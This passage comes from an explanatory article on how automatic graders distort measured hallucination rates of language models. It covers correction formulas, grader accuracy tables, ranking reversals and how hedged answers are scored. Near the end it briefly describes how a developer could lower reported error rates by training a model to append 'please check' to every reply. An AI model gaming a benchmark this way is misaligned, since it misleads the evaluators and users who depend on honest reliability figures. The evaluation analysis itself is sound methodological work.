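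√( o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₂ ) / (s − f)

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labeled responses produce a 95% interval 10 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish 1% from 2%. With the grader above and a true rate of 2%, a standard error of half a point requires about 2,500 labeled sound summaries, even if the grader has scored an unlimited number of others. The number of labeled hallucinated summaries matters much less because t² is tiny. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten of each kind, to learn which kind needs more labels.

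People could reach the same precision without a grader by labeling about 800 random summaries for each model. The correction therefore saves work only if the tester can reuse the same 2,500 labels for at least four models. Reusing them assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every model's summaries.

### How often graders agree with people

Tamber and colleagues tested several graders on the same human-labeled summaries from four datasets. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of hallucinated summaries a grader catches and the percentage of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Each grader in the table judges whole summaries, and GPT-4o and o3-mini use the same prompt.

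| Dataset | HHEM-2.1-Open | Bespoke-MiniCheck | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 76.6% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| RAGTruth | 64.4% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| TofuEval | 69.4% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Average | 65.8% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |

HHEM-2.1-Open is by far the smallest of these graders whose size is public, with 110 million parameters against 7 billion for Bespoke-MiniCheck. Its 64.4% on RAGTruth is still disappointing, because its training included other examples from that dataset. FaithBench is an unfairly hard test for HHEM because it uses articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, disagreed most often. HHEM did better there (66.7%) when it judged one claim at a time.

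These figures are for the version of HHEM that anyone can download. Tamber and colleagues write that the leaderboard relied on this version, but Vectara says its rankings come from the commercial HHEM-2.1. The commercial version may be better. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that the upgraded model detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but both are older than the rival graders in the table.

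Balanced accuracy also shows how much a grader shrinks the gap between two models. If s and f are the same for both models, the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by s − f, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A true gap of 10 points would appear as about 3 points at HHEM-2.1-Open's average balanced accuracy of 65.8%, and as 5.5 points at GPT-4o's 77.4%.

#### A grader that sees human labels

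To improve on these results, Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge. Before asking a language model to judge a summary, it shows the model other summaries of the same article with hallucinations marked by people. With o3-mini as the grader, its balanced accuracy was 84% on FaithBench, a dataset of 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 articles. FaithBench's four human labels include "unwanted", for content that is contradicted or unsupported, and "benign", for content that is absent from the article but supported by general knowledge, such as "Paris, France" where the article has only "Paris". Unclear cases are labeled "questionable".

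| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Even with perfect graders, the hallucination rate for this dataset could range from 53% to 73%, depending on whether a tester counts only the unwanted cases or all the cases people marked. That choice also changes the models' ranking.

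The team also built a leaderboard on FaithJudge, and *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists some of its results. This leaderboard uses different articles and some different tasks from Vectara's older test, as well as a different grader, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the grader.

| Model | HHEM, older test | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% (preview version) | 6.3% |
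| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 7.7% | 9.8% |

DeepSeek R1 has the highest hallucination rate of the five models under HHEM but the second-lowest under FaithJudge. GPT-4o's rate is ten times as high under FaithJudge as under HHEM.

Human labels from one set of articles and models can't safely correct the rates from another. For example, correcting FaithJudge's 6.3% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the error rates from FaithBench, where s was 81% and f was 13%, gives (6.3 − 13.3) / (81.3 − 13.3), or about −10%. A hallucination rate can't be negative, so FaithJudge must have wrongly flagged far less than 13% of Gemini's sound responses.

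### When a biased grader still ranks models correctly

People who rely on automatic graders can reply that they want to know which model is better and don't need the exact rate. The formula supports them up to a point. It can be rewritten as

o = f + (s − f) × t

If the grader flags hallucinated summaries more often than sound ones, and s and f are the same for every model, then a model with a higher true rate also has a higher expected observed rate, so the ranking is correct apart from chance. An error in the estimate of f shifts all the corrected rates by almost the same amount, so it has little effect on comparisons between models.

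Grader errors do make chance matter more, though. Separating true rates of 1% and 2% by two standard errors takes about 1,200 summaries from each model with a perfect grader. It takes about 6,500 with the grader that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of faithful summaries, because the gap between the measured rates is smaller and the false alarms add noise. Vectara's new test is large enough for this, but the older one, with 831 documents, was not.

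The more serious risk is that s and f differ between models. Suppose model A has a true rate of 2% and model B 4%, and the grader catches 90% of hallucinations from either. A paraphrases more freely, so the grader wrongly flags 6% of its sound summaries but only 3% of B's. The observed rates are then 7.7% for A and 6.5% for B, which ranks the worse model first. When true rates are this low, a difference of less than two percentage points in the false-alarm rate is enough to reverse the order.

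The FaithBench results contain signs of such differences. FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than people had marked as unwanted. Tamber and colleagues also compared each leaderboard's ranking of ten models with the ranking from human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge reversed 6 and Vectara's existing leaderboard reversed 16. A random order would reverse about 22. Some of Vectara's 16 reversals probably occurred because its leaderboard used different articles, and FaithJudge had the advantage of seeing human labels for the same articles.

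#### Two graders, one wrong answer

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides a cleaner test, in which two graders marked the same answers to questions with a known answer key. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark, and the models answering them were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen in percentage points. A minus sign means Gemma appeared to be behind.

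| Subject and method | True lead | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, raw grades | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Math, corrected with shared labels | +0.3 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Math, PPI++ | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Biology, raw grades | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Biology, corrected with shared labels | +4.8 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Biology, PPI++ | +4.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

In biology, both graders rated the better model much worse than the other, and the 95% intervals for the raw grades excluded a tie. A tester who switched graders would have got nearly the same result and might have taken it as confirmation. Two graders can agree because they make the same mistakes, so only human labels or an answer key can show that a ranking is right.

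The shared-label correction, which applies Rogan and Gladen's formula with one set of error rates for both models, gave worse results than no correction. The graders were much better at judging Qwen's biology answers than Gemma's. For the grader Mistral Large, s − f (Youden's J) was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma, close to the 0 expected from guessing. The correction divides by an average of such values, which magnifies the bias instead of removing it.

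PPI++, an alternative method, needs human labels for each model. It starts with the accuracy people found in the labeled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's scores on the full test and on that sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment gets little weight. In biology, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

Fiedler recommends that testers publish s, f and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and treat a large difference in J between two models as a warning. This check can miss distortions. In math, the intervals for that difference included zero with both graders, yet the raw grades showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were almost exactly level. A biased grader is therefore least reliable for ranking closely matched models. When Artificial Analysis changed the AA-Omniscience grader in 2026, a net score moved by 3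 points, as large as the gap between many neighboring models on a leaderboard.

### Relatives of the grader, and longer answers

A grader might be lenient toward models from its own family, whose phrasing and mistakes resemble its own. In Fiedler's results, Gemma 4 31B graded Gemma 3 and was slightly more lenient toward it than Mistral Large was, by 0.8 points in math and 1.2 in biology. Those differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the results, and both graders still rated Gemma 3 too low relative to Qwen.

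FaithJudge's grader, o3-mini, flagged 12.5% of its own responses, twice its rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that o3-mini doesn't strongly favor its own responses, although its true hallucination rate on those tasks could be higher than 12.5%. These results don't rule out a bias of one or two percentage points, which is enough to reorder models with low error rates.

FACTS Grounding, a similar test from Google DeepMind (2024), combines verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the score doesn't depend on a single developer's model. Combining graders limits the effect of any one grader's bias toward particular models, but it doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Tamber and colleagues tried majority voting for FaithJudge, balanced accuracy was 80% to 81%, compared with 84% for o3-mini alone.

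The effect of length is harder to assess, because a longer summary has more opportunities for real errors. On Vectara's older test, summaries by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ averaged 202 words and had a hallucination rate of 16.1%, while GPT-4o's averaged 78 words and had a rate of 1.5%. This comparison doesn't show whether the grader is biased against long summaries. Longer summaries also don't always have higher rates. The first version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 77 words and had a rate of 14.3%, while the May version averaged 139 words and had a rate of 7.7%. To isolate a bias, a tester could add accurate sentences to existing summaries and check whether the grader's verdicts change.

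### Partial answers, hedged guesses and disclaimers

Graders sometimes disagree because a response fits more than one label, not because one of them made a mistake. Suppose a closed-book question asks for the month and year a bridge opened, and the reference answer is May 1931.

| Response | Reason to mark it wrong | Reason to mark it as an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| "1931, but I don't know the month." | It lacks half of the answer. | It admits to not knowing the rest and states nothing false. |
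| "Possibly June 1931, or maybe July." | Both guesses are wrong. | It doesn't commit to either. |
| "June 1931. I can't confirm this, so please check." | It gives a definite, false answer. | It tells the user not to rely on the answer. |

Under the grading rules described earlier, SimpleQA would probably class the first response as not attempted. SimpleQA Verified would class the second the same way, but the original SimpleQA might mark it wrong. The third response is the hardest to grade because its first sentence is an ordinary wrong answer, but a grader that gives more weight to its second sentence would not mark the response wrong.

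The choice can change the hallucination rate more than a new model does. Suppose a model's responses to 100 test questions are 47 right answers, 23 wrong answers, 20 plain abstentions and 10 guesses with a disclaimer. Three of the guesses are right and seven are wrong.

| Measure | Grader judges the guess | Grader counts an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 47% |
| Attempt rate | 80% | 70% |
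| Error rate over all questions | 30% | 23% |
| Error rate over attempted answers | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Error rate over non-correct responses | 60% | 43.4% |
| Net score (× 100) | +20 | +24 |

The error rate over non-correct responses falls by almost 17 points, though the model's text is unchanged. The size of the drop varies between models, because a model that adds a disclaimer to every answer gains far more from the second rule than one that never does. If the grader always counted a guess with a disclaimer as an abstention, a developer could lower every error rate by training a model to end each reply with "please check". But a grader that always judged the guess would give no credit for a useful warning.

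Summaries can also contain hedged claims. If an article doesn't say where a company is based, "the company, probably based in Ohio" is an honest inference that the source doesn't support. Vectara's new prompt forbids inference, so a strict grader should flag the phrase. HHEM gives each summary a single score, so leaderboard readers can't tell how many of the failures were hedged. Publishing the number of hedged responses separately would let readers decide whether to treat them as hallucinations.
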